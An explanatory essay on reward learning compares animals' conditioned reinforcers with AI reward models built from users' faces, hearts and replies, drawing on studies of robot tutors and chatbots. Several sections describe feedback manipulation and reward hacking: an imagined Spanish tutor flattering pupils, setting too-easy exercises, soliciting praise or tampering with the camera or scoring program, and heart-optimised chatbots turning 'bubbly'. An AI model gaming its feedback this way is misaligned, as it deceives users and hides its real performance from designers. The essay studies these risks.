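# Risks when an AI learns which human reactions count as reward

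## Reward, conditioned reinforcers and learned reward models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to make a number called the reward as large as possible over time. A chess program's reward can come directly from the rules of the game, but the reward for a program meant to help people usually has to come from the people. One way to get it is to train a second program to score human reactions, such as a smile, a word of thanks or a complaint. Psychologists have long studied something similar in animals. A rat or a dog will learn to work for a sound that regularly comes just before food, which psychologists call a conditioned reinforcer. Their findings about how conditioned reinforcers fail are an imperfect guide to what could go wrong with a machine whose reward is also learned.

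### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is the program that learns and chooses, and the *environment* is everything else, including the people the agent deals with. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes the two as interacting in steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. One step later it receives a single number, the reward, and a description of the new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule that links states to actions, and the agent learns by changing this policy so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try actions whose results it does not yet know.

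*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same book, gives examples of typical rewards. An agent learning chess gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. An agent learning to leave a maze often gets −1 for each step it takes inside. For a robot that collects empty soda cans, Sutton and Barto suggest +1 per can and negative reward when the robot bumps into things "or when somebody yells at it", which makes a human reaction part of the reward.

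The agent's objective is the total over the long run, and most versions count later rewards for less. If R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets the discount, the total is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A *value function* is the agent's learned estimate of the average G from a given state onward. Reward and value can differ greatly. For example, a chess position in which the agent will certainly checkmate two moves later brings a reward of 0 but has a value close to 1. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary because values only predict rewards, but the agent uses values to choose its actions.

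In the chapter, Sutton and Barto warn that a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. They always place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it runs inside the same machine, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The word "arbitrarily" matters because an agent must be able to influence its reward in order to learn. A chess agent does this with every move, but it cannot simply set its reward to +1.

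### The click and the food

A *primary reinforcer* is something that rewards an animal without prior learning, such as food when the animal is hungry. A *conditioned reinforcer* is a once neutral signal that the animal will work for because it was paired with a primary reinforcer. (Many authors write "secondary reinforcer" for the same thing.)

The familiar example is the clicker, a small plastic device that makes a sharp two-toned sound. The trainer first clicks and immediately hands over food, repeating this until the dog has connected the two. Trainers call this "charging the clicker", as Dorey and Cox (2018) explain in *Function matters*. After that, the trainer clicks at the moment the dog does the desired thing, then gives it food. The click is useful because a trainer can rarely get food to a dog in the instant after a jump, while the dog hears a click immediately, even across a field.

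*What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which the behaviourist B. F. Skinner exposed rats to a clicking sound paired with food, then gave them a lever that produced the click but no food. The rats learned to press the lever, but each click without food weakened the connection between the two, a process psychologists call extinction. According to *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025), the standard laboratory version uses a visual cue instead of the click and gets the same result. This result doesn't show whether the rat wants the cue itself or still hopes for food. To find out, psychologists use a devaluation test, in which they make the food worthless and check whether the rat keeps pressing.

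The case for conditioned reinforcement rests on the lever experiments, and the clicker is more useful as an illustration than as evidence. Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues pooled six studies of practical training and found a medium effect (0.77 on an index whose maximum is 1), but they compared training with a period of no training at all, so the result does not separate the click's effect from the food's. Dorey and Cox looked for studies with a proper control group. In four of the five they counted, adding a click or a similar signal to food did not speed up learning. In the fifth, dwarf goats learned faster, but they also heard a different tone after each mistake, which may explain the difference. Dorey and Cox concluded that published research had not shown the click to work as a conditioned reinforcer in practical training. The click may only mark the right moment or bridge the wait for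 food. Many trainers insist on food after every click, so ordinary training rarely tests whether the click is reinforcing on its own.

Reinforcement learning took over the idea early. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, compares the reward to primary reinforcement and the agent's predictions of reward to conditioned reinforcement. In many algorithms the agent adjusts its policy by the following quantity, in which V stands for the value function:

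reward received + γ × V(new state) − V(old state)

Suppose food is worth 1, there is no significant discounting, and a click has preceded food so reliably that its value is also 1. An agent in a state of value 0.2 presses a lever and hears the click. The reward is 0, but the temporal-difference error is 0 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the algorithm strengthens lever-pressing just as it would if food had arrived. In this comparison, food corresponds to the reward and the click to a state with a high learned value.

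### Why designers train a reward model

A few lines of code can detect checkmate, but nobody can write code that reliably detects whether actual users are well served. To make rewards easier to write by hand, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives non-experts a procedure for breaking a task into basic objectives, finding measurable variables that capture them, and choosing a subset of those variables as the terms of the reward. The weights still come from asking people which outcomes they prefer, and someone must name variables that a machine can measure.

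The alternative is a *reward model*, a learned program that takes in observations and outputs the reward. Typically, people compare two answers, or two stretches of a robot's behaviour, and a neural network learns to give the one they prefer a higher score. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the usual recipe for language models since OpenAI's InstructGPT: train the language model on example answers, train a reward model on human rankings of its outputs, then apply reinforcement learning with the reward model supplying the reward. In that recipe, people give judgements because they are asked to. A reward model can also take in people's reactions as they use a system in the ordinary way, and David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed that future agents learn from such signals.

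A learned reward model is an estimate, however good its data. *FLoRA* (2025), a paper on adapting robots to new preferences, calls the trained network a proxy for the actual reward function, which is unknown. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses r for the true reward, which no one can observe, and r̂ for the learned approximation. Designers can check r̂ against further human judgements but not against r.

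A reward model is trained by the designers and scores what has just happened. The agent itself learns a value function, which predicts the scores still to come. The two are easy to confuse because both are learned and both output a number for how good things are.

This difference complicates the comparison with the click. A reward model learns to score smiles highly because they tended to occur when people were well served, much as the click became a conditioned reinforcer because it occurred with food. But for the agent, the score is the reward itself, as food is for the animal. Rigoli notes that an animal gradually stops working for a signal that repeatedly comes without food. If a reward model gives the full score to a smile from someone who wasn't well served, the agent still receives its full reward. Its learning rule has no way to detect the missing benefit, so someone outside the system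 has to notice and retrain the reward model.

### The feedback channel

One example is a conversational AI tutor that teaches Spanish by video and chat. A model computes the tutor's reward from the pupil's face and messages. The *intended outcome*, what the designers want the tutor to bring about, is that the pupil learns Spanish.

Robots fairly close to this exist. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, put a furry robot the size of a teddy bear into three preschool classrooms, where it played a Spanish vocabulary game with children aged three to five over two months. An animated toucan on a tablet taught the words. The robot's part was encouragement, and it learned from each child's face which kind of encouragement to give. Between the tutor's act and the change in its policy lies a chain of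 links, the *feedback channel*:

| Link | The imagined tutor | The robot of Gordon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's act | Explains a verb, praises, jokes, sets an easier exercise | One of seven responses, among them excitement, a laugh, a yawn and no response |
| The person's beliefs and feelings | The pupil thinks the lesson is going well, or feels bored | The child's mood and attention |
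| The visible reaction | A smile, a frown, "thanks, that helped" | The child's facial expression |
| The sensor | Webcam and chat log | A smartphone beside the robot |
| The reward model | A network trained to score faces and messages | Commercial face-reading software, plus a fixed formula |
| The reward | One number per exchange | A number from 0 to 100 |
| The update | Acts with high scores become more frequent | The algorithm revises a table of 24 states by 7 responses |

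The software estimated two things from the face: valence, or how positive the expression looked, on a scale from −100 to 100, and engagement, from 0 to 100. The formula was

reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

so a child with a valence of 50 and an engagement of 80 earned the robot 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 80 = 78. Learning Spanish appears nowhere in it. The robot did have a record of whether the child's last answer was right, and could choose its response accordingly, but a right answer added nothing to the reward unless it showed on the child's face.

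Gordon and colleagues compared nine children whose robot learned in this way with nine whose robot kept its initial policy. From the first session to the last, average valence rose by 7 points in the first group and fell by 18 in the second. The children learned some of the Spanish words, mostly those the game repeated most often, but the comparison between the groups covered mood, not vocabulary. The approach was reasonable, since a discouraged child soon stops paying attention. But valence rose in the ten seconds after the robot nodded or leaned forward with interest, so the robot could earn reward without the child learning any Spanish.

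Researchers at the same laboratory based part of a robot's reward on the intended outcome. In *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) had the robot tell stories to children who were learning English or growing up bilingual. Half of the reward came from engagement, computed from the child's face and whether the child answered the robot's questions. The other half came from the child's retelling of the story. This half was highest when the child reused phrases with a new word and with grammar at or above the child's own level, and lowest when no phrase matched the story. Children with this robot learned more of the target words than children whose robot followed a fixed curriculum. The study had no group whose robot learned from engagement alone, so its results don't show how much the second half of the reward contributed.

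In the tutor example, the pupil's progress affects the reward only through what the pupil feels and shows. Good teaching can produce a pleased face, but so can flattery, exercises so easy that the pupil feels fluent, or a request for a kind word at the end of the lesson. An agent with more access might tamper with the camera feed or the scoring program. These shortcuts are all *feedback manipulation*, which means raising the reward by acting on part of the feedback channel instead of bringing about the intended outcome. Some need no plan or understanding, because trial and error strengthens whatever scores well. In animals, too, the value of a learned signal can drift, the animal can pursue the signal over the thing it stood for, and a counterfeit can trigger the same response. Animals mostly take their signals as they come, so these problems seem at least as likely in an agent that can act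 on its own feedback.

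## How a machine learns reward from faces, words and clicks

When developers train a language model, an expert usually judges its answers before anyone has acted on them. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, and they want to move away from it. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, so an agent trained on the expert's judgements can't discover recipes that the expert underrates. Someone who has eaten the cake can say whether it was good. Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward "grounded" because it measures a consequence of the agent's actions.

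### A reward network that users correct

In one design, the reward model is a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the rest of the environment as input. The user's goal determines which signals count. For "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it could return the user's exam results. The network is also fine-tuned using users' reports of how satisfied they are.

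Silver and Sutton describe this as bi-level optimisation, which means one optimisation nested inside another. They give no formula, but the idea is easy to write down. Let w stand for the adjustable numbers inside the network and r_w for the reward it outputs:

- inner level: find the policy π_w that makes the long-run total of r_w as large as possible
- outer level: adjust w so that users are as satisfied as possible with π_w

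The inner level can run all day on signals that machines collect without asking anybody, while the outer level needs only an occasional report.

For the Spanish tutor, exam results are far closer to the intended outcome than a smile is, but the outer level, which adjusts the reward, still depends on a human reaction. Suppose a pupil's marks are rising, but the pupil finds the lessons tedious and reports low satisfaction. Fine-tuning then moves the reward away from exam results and towards whatever accompanies contented pupils, which might be easier exercises. Sometimes that would be the right correction, as when a tutor drills a child to tears, and Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to "identify and correct any misalignment". But nothing in the design separates good corrections from bad ones. Silver and Sutton also note that the human feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective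 and the network as a means to it. The essay reports no experiment, so the evidence on how well a network can learn to read reactions comes from smaller systems.

### Faces

Older systems learned from key presses. In the TAMER framework, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone modelled on clicker training, a person watches an agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad, and the agent learns to predict the presses. People press a lot at first and then tire of it. Facial expressions take no effort, so Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) tested whether they could replace the keys in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*.

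The researchers recruited 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, and kept the data of 498. Each visitor had up to 15 minutes to train a character in a version of the video game Super Mario, using keys worth +1 and −1, while a camera filmed the visitor's face. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the character, though only the keys did. Some also saw a leaderboard comparing them with the family or friends training alongside them. Afterwards the researchers trained a neural network to predict which key a visitor had pressed from two seconds of video centred on the key press. They tested the network on people whose videos it had not been trained on.

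| Condition | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Told that expressions would count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Random guessing scored about 50%. Visitors who believed that the character was learning from their faces exaggerated their expressions, so part of the 78% comes from deliberate signalling. An assistant watching someone who isn't performing for it would probably score closer to 66%, and perhaps lower, because every clip showed a person who had just made a judgement.

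Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded training sessions, replacing the key presses with the network's guesses. In the condition with both the leaderboard and the instruction, the character reached a score of around 10. It would have reached around 20 if every guess had been right. In the other three conditions, it did only slightly better than with random feedback. Li and colleagues warn that outside an experiment, people smile for many reasons unrelated to the agent.

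In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used facial reactions instead of key presses. To label a reaction as good or bad news, they needed viewers who wanted the agent to succeed at a task with a known reward, so they paid viewers in proportion to the agent's earnings. Seventeen people watched the agent drive a small bus around a grid. The agent received +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers knew that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but nobody asked them to teach the agent.

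The first stage of EMPATHIC trains the reward model. Existing software extracts the movements of the head and facial muscles from each video frame. A neural network takes a short stretch of these movements around each event and outputs the probabilities that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. The network receives no information about the game, so that designers can reuse it for other tasks.

In the second stage, a new agent starts out not knowing what passengers, roadblocks and parked cars are worth. It keeps a probability for each of the six ways to rank them and updates it after each event:

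new probability of a ranking ∝ old probability × how well the viewer's face fits the event under that ranking

The agent then follows a nearly optimal policy for whichever ranking is most probable.

Before relying on a network, the six authors tried the job themselves, watching the faces with the objects in the game disguised. Their average rank correlation was 0.21, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. With three objects, this means they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one of the six was clearly better than chance. The trained network beat chance on new recordings of the same 17 people. In a live test with ten new viewers, nine of the agents earned more than an agent acting at random, and seven ended up assigning the highest probability to a ranking that led to the best behaviour. The network also transferred to a task in which a robot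 sorted cans from other rubbish. When Cui and colleagues averaged the network's scores over all viewers, the resulting ranking of eight runs had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking.

So a face carries some information about what an agent has just done, and pooling many faces helps. But the conditions were favourable, because the viewers had nothing else to attend to, the agent's acts had no large long-term consequences, and payment made everyone want what the designers wanted. A pupil's goal can differ from that of the tutor's designers, for example when the pupil would like to finish early.

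### What a smile is evidence of

Psychologists dispute whether a face reveals an emotion. In a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and that the same movement can go with different emotions. Cui and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in their own data source, where a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They also cite psychologists who regard facial expressions partly as tools for influencing other people, which would mean that a pupil may smile at a tutor to be polite.

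Random errors in reading people's reactions matter less than systematic ones. If the reward model misreads faces at random, the mistakes tend to cancel out over many exchanges. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) gives some support for this. It describes robots that learned from feedback decoded from people's EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp. For several of the participants, these robots eventually performed about as well as robots with a detailed hand-written reward, and decoding that was only better than chance was often enough. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so more data doesn't correct them. If a pupil smiles politely whenever an explanation is confusing, further confusing explanations will only make the reward model's mistake more consequential.

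### Hearts and replies

Most people type to AI systems, and recent successors to these experiments take their reward from text and clicks. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) presents a dialogue system whose reward depends on the user's next emotion: +1 if positive, 0 if neutral, −1 if negative. The system generates several responses to the same message and learns from how each compares with the others, so no response is reinforced just because the user would have been cheerful anyway. During training, a program simulates the user, producing both the next message and its emotion.

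In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied real users of Meta's chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They add one to about one message in a thousand, most often in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often to say goodbye. The researchers chose hearts over other signals partly because hearts best predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up.

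They built the system as follows:

1. They collected a million responses, each with up to ten earlier turns of conversation, and included enough hearts to make up 10% of the examples.
2. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart.
3. They used this estimate as one of three rewards for a larger chatbot, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety trained on the judgements of paid annotators. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four responses and learned from the one that the relevant reward model scored highest.

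The heart model's average score closely tracked the change in hearts from real users, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. In a live test with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, adding a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

These are good results for predicting and producing hearts, but they don't show whether users were better off. Second-week retention doesn't show this either, because people also return to things that do them no good. Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy for satisfaction and do not claim to optimise satisfaction directly. They found that the model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, since few people send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them. The most visible change in the chatbot was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Helpfulness scores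 fell as the weight on hearts rose, and pushing too hard for hearts led to reward hacking.

A method from March 2026 has no separate reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the fact that a language model can usually correct itself once a user has complained. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO only, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. The researchers show the model the original question again together with the objection, and compute how probable each word of its old answer has now become. Each word then receives the score

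log P(word | conversation and the user's next message) − log P(word | conversation)

For example, if the probability of continuing after "YES" drops from 0.5 to 0.05, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes that continuation less likely.

Kleine Buening and colleagues applied this method to 14,000 real conversations between people and older OpenAI models. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on every test they ran, such as from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions. A smaller model improved more on one test of general quality, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding problems. They also prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model, the score for a whole answer equals the user's own hidden reward for it, up to a correction term. The method therefore still learns from a reward, but it uses the language model's interpretation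 of the user's reply instead of a reward model. Complaints about format are easy to interpret correctly, but a delighted reply to flattery would presumably make flattery more likely in the same way.

### When nobody labels the reactions

*Interaction-grounded learning* starts with almost no information about which reactions are good, unlike these systems, which get some from key presses, payments, or the plain meaning of a heart or a complaint. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) addresses cases such as a smart speaker whose owner has a private way of showing annoyance. The agent sees a context x, chooses an action a, and observes a reaction y. It never observes the reward r, which is either 1 or 0. It has to learn a policy and, at the same time, a *decoder* that turns reactions into guesses about r.

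This is possible because random behaviour is usually bad. The algorithm compares the reactions to a candidate policy with the reactions to random acts, and searches for the policy and decoder that make the decoded rewards differ most. Xie and colleagues show that this difference equals

(true success rate of the policy − true success rate of random acts) × (average decoder output when r = 1 − average decoder output when r = 0)

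Suppose the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and random actions succeed 10% of the time. With a perfect decoder, the product is (0.8 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.7. A decoder that reverses good and bad, paired with a policy that always fails, gives (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the correct reading scores higher. If random actions succeeded half the time, the reversed reading would score 0.5 and the correct one only 0.3.

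In a test, the agent had to name handwritten digits. It saw a picture of a 1 after a right answer and a picture of a 0 after a wrong one, but wasn't told which picture meant it was right. It learned to name 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for an agent that received the reward itself.

The formula holds only if the context and the act affect the reaction solely through the hidden reward. The 2021 paper states this as conditional independence, meaning that y is statistically independent of x and a once r is fixed. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, prove that no algorithm can be sure of succeeding without some assumption of this kind. They relax the original assumption by letting the reaction depend on the act as well as the reward, which suits cases like a brain scan that registers both what the person has just been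 shown and whether they approve of it.

*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) lets the meaning of a reaction depend on the person, because people use likes and clicks differently. Its algorithm tries to work out from a user's reaction which item the user saw. If the reaction makes an item more than twice as probable as before, the algorithm infers that the user was not indifferent. It can't tell delight from disgust this way, and an early version with only two hidden states sometimes optimised for dislikes. The researchers added a third state and supplied some reactions known to be negative. On data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, the new version got about 8% fewer dislikes than the existing system, while a version that maximised clicks got about 31% more. Microsoft Research's *Inferring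 rewards through interaction* reports that the method also outperformed the product's hand-built reward, but the results in the 2022 paper list the two as equivalent.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, gave the personalised version its first performance guarantees. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extended it to conversations of several steps in which the user reacts only at the end. They assume that users react to the quality of the final result, not to how the agent got there.

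| Version | Once these are fixed | the reaction is independent of |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2021 | the reward | the context and the act |
| Xie and colleagues, 2022 | the reward and the act | the context |
| Maghakian and colleagues, 2022, and Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | the reward and the context, which includes the person | the act |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | the reward, the context and the state just before the last act | the last act and everything before that state |

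### How flattery breaks the assumption

Let r = 1 when an exchange with the Spanish tutor teaches the pupil something, and suppose the tutor can either explain a verb or flatter the pupil. The numbers are invented:

| | Explaining | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pupil learns something | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a smile if the pupil learned | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of a smile if not | 20% | 90% |
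| Smiles overall | 56% | 90% |

The 2021 assumption requires the two middle rows to have the same figure in both columns, and they don't. If random acts earn a smile 25% of the time, a decoder that counts smiles as success scores flattery 65 points above random behaviour and explanation only 31 points above it. The algorithm therefore chooses flattery, which teaches the pupil a sixth as often as explanation does.

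Fitting a decoder to each person doesn't help, because here the same pupil reacts differently to two acts. The 2022 version for brain scans allows smiles to depend on the act. But it also requires that, for every act, some way of reading the reaction separates success from failure perfectly. If a pupil smiles at flattery 90% of the time whether the act succeeds or fails, the smile can't separate them. The 2026 version rules out flattery as the last act. It permits earlier flattery that changes the state of the conversation, but the final reaction must still reveal the reward exactly, and a charmed pupil's smile won't. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can depend on the content as well as the person. They call the problem intractable if that dependence can take any form, but hope it can be solved for a restricted form.

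Letting r stand for the pupil's pleasure rescues the assumption. Smiles then depend on the tutor's act mostly through that pleasure, much as the theory requires, and the algorithm can succeed by learning to please. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) trains the decoder so that, once the decoded reward is known, the reaction carries as little further information as possible about the context and the act. Applied to the tutor, this procedure would probably favour pleasure over learning as the hidden reward, because pleasure explains the smiles better.

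## When a signal becomes wanted for itself

A rat that works for a click without food may want the click itself or may still be hoping for food. Rigoli describes this as the difference between an end, which has value of its own, and a means, which doesn't. For someone who opens the fridge to get chocolate, the chocolate might be worth 10 and the fridge 0. Some things are both, like running for a person who enjoys it and wants to stay healthy.

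### Making the food worthless

Pressing looks the same in both cases, so psychologists use a devaluation test to separate them:

1. They pair a cue, such as a light, with food until the rat has learned the connection.
2. With the cue absent, they let the rat eat the food and then inject lithium chloride, which makes the rat sick. After this the rat avoids the food.
3. They give the rat a lever that produces the cue but no food.

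If the rat wants the cue only as a step towards food, it should ignore the lever.

The test works only if the rat has learned that the food is now bad. Rigoli describes a study in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and some then ate until they were full. When they were tested without food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones, because they had never eaten this food on a full stomach. When the lever produced food again, they soon stopped. Making the rat sick avoids this problem, because it experiences the food and the nausea together, and the experimenter can check that the rat then refuses the food.

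Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, ran the test with sugar water. The rats worked for the cue even though the sugar now repelled them. This is the main evidence that a signal can become wanted for itself.

Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, got the same result with flavoured sugar pellets. They devalued the pellets for one group of rats by making the rats sick right after eating them. A control group had the pellets and the sickness on different days. Each rat could then press a lever or pull a chain, one of which produced the food cue for one second and the other a control cue for the same time. Across both groups, the rats worked more for the food cue (p = 0.043, meaning that chance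 alone would produce such a difference about 4% of the time). Devaluing the pellets had no detectable effect. This experiment had only 11 rats, but 12 healthy rats in a second experiment behaved the same way.

In *Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats*, Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger (2010) tested 27 rats, some on amphetamine, using three seconds of darkness as the cue. The difference between the devalued and control groups was again not significant (p = 0.11). These experiments make it hard to believe that rats work for a cue only to get the food. They don't show that a cue keeps all of its value, because samples this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

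### Wanting the cue, the food or both

Rats can also want a cue as a means to the food it predicts. Burke and colleagues showed this with a cue that predicted a particular food but nothing better than usual. They taught five rats that one light preceded, for example, banana pellets and another preceded grape pellets, two flavours that rats like equally. Then they added a new sound to each light and followed both combinations with banana pellets. The sound added to the banana light told the rats nothing new, since the light already predicted banana. The sound added to the grape light came with a change of flavour but no gain in value, so the rats could connect it with banana and little else.

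The rats worked about as much for the sound that predicted the change of flavour as for a fully trained light, and far more than for the redundant sound (p = 0.006). Burke and colleagues also report a companion study in which devaluing the food stopped rats from working for this kind of cue entirely. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area, didn't work for this kind of cue either, but they still worked as usual for an ordinary cue. So an ordinary cue probably has two sources of appeal, and after devaluation a rat can still respond to the one that doesn't depend on the food.

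The balance between them seems to vary from rat to rat. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats with a lever that slid into the cage for eight seconds while a light flashed. Then the lever withdrew and a drop of sugar water arrived in a receptacle beside it. The rats didn't have to do anything to get the sugar, but some spent much of the eight seconds pressing the lever, which psychologists call sign tracking. Others kept checking the receptacle, which is called goal tracking. Earlier research cited in the paper found that only sign trackers will later work to make the cue appear.

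Half the rats then became sick after drinking sugar water. In a test without sugar, these rats pressed the lever more than before and tended to visit the receptacle less. Almost all of the change came from the goal trackers, while the sign trackers behaved much as before. Among the rats that became sick, earlier preference for the lever or receptacle explained 40% of the variation in how much their behaviour changed, compared with almost none among the control rats.

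The labels exaggerate the contrast, because Morrison and colleagues divided the rats at the middle of the range. Their scale runs from −1 for a rat that only visits the receptacle to +1 for one that only presses the lever. The dividing line was −0.47, so many of the "sign trackers" still visited the receptacle more than they pressed the lever. Approaching a cue also differs from working to produce one. The effect may also depend on the task being simple. Morrison and colleagues cite two studies with two levers and two kinds of food in which devaluation did reduce lever pressing. They suggest that keeping track of several foods makes rats rely more on what each cue predicts.

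### Signals of signals

In second-order conditioning, a new signal precedes an older signal instead of food. Rigoli describes an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rescorla in which a light came before food, and later a tone came before the light, with no food. After Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone, so the tone's effect no longer depended on the food's value. Similarly, in experiments with electric shocks, rats stopped fearing a signal that had once preceded a shock but still feared a second signal that had only ever preceded the first.

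Rescorla's light lost its effect, while Parkinson's rats kept working for a similar cue. To explain the difference, Rigoli proposes that a cue paired directly with food is both a means and an end, whereas a second-order cue is only an end. That fits the results of Burke and colleagues, but the two experiments also differed in that Rescorla recorded the animals' reactions when a signal appeared, while Parkinson and colleagues recorded work to make it appear. According to Rigoli, nobody has yet run the devaluation test on animals working for a second-order cue.

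An animal can know that a signal leads to food without wanting the signal for itself. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, played 22 rats a noise followed by a tone 12 times, before either sound was linked to food. Over the next four days, they followed the tone with sugar pellets 48 times. The rats then had one lever that played the noise and another that played a control sound, and they pressed both equally little. When the levers instead played the tone and its own control sound, the rats pressed more for the tone.

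The rats went to the food port when they heard the noise, so they had learned that it led to the tone, but they wouldn't work to hear it. In a second experiment, Sharpe and colleagues gave 15 rats the same pairings in the opposite order, so that the tone already predicted food when the noise began to precede it. These rats worked for the noise about as much as for the tone. To become wanted for itself, a signal apparently has to precede something that is valuable at the time, and learning later where it leads isn't enough.

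### How value spreads backwards

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's rule from 1972 is one of the most common models of how a signal acquires value:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α × (R(t) − V(t))

V is the signal's value, R is the worth of the food that follows it on trial t, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the food is worth 1 and α is 0.2. Each pairing of click and food closes a fifth of the gap between V and R, so the click's value rises from 0 to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and, after five pairings, 0.67. If food then stops following the click, R is 0 and the value falls to 0.54 after the next click.

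In a devaluation test, the food makes the rat sick while the click is absent. The rule updates the click's value only on trials with the click, so the value stays at 0.67. This is roughly what Parkinson and colleagues found.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain second-order conditioning, because a noise followed by a tone but no food has an R of 0 and never gains value. Temporal-difference learning solves this by counting the value of whatever comes next, discounted by γ:

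V(old) ← V(old) + α × [R + γ × V(new) − V(old)]

The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error. With α at 0.05, γ at 0.9 and the numbers of pairings that Sharpe and colleagues used, the rule gives these values at the end of training:

| Order of training | Value of the tone | Value of the noise | What the rats worked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise before tone, then tone before food | 0.91 | 0 | The tone |
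| Tone before food, then noise before tone | 0.49 | 0.28 | Both, about equally |

When the noise–tone pairings come first, the tone has no value yet to pass back to the noise. When they come last, the noise gains value from the tone, while the tone loses some because no food follows it. The rule correctly predicts the effect of the order, but it wrongly predicts a difference between the two sounds in the second experiment.

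Other findings don't fit the idea that animals rely only on stored values. Goal trackers made fewer visits to the receptacle before they had ever found the devalued sugar there. This requires a rat to remember which food is coming and take into account what that food is worth now. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of learning model-based, because it relies on a model of what leads to what. Animals seem to use both this and model-free learning, such as temporal-difference learning with stored values.

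### Does stored value turn into reward?

Rigoli argues that a cue comes to be wanted for itself in two steps. It first acquires stored value through model-free learning. Later, when the animal decides what to do, this value enters its reward function, and the cue itself counts as a rewarding outcome. Rigoli suggests that evolution favoured this because it saves effort. Working out every route to food is as impractical as calculating a whole game of chess, so it helps to treat something usually useful, such as money, as worth having and stop the calculation there.

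Rigoli considers the objection that stored value can't, by definition, be part of the reward function, because a value predicts reward and a prediction of food isn't food. Rigoli finds this too strict. Anyone who asks whether a reward function can be learned has to allow that values learned from experience might enter it. If so, the results Parkinson and colleagues found in rats are evidence that they do.

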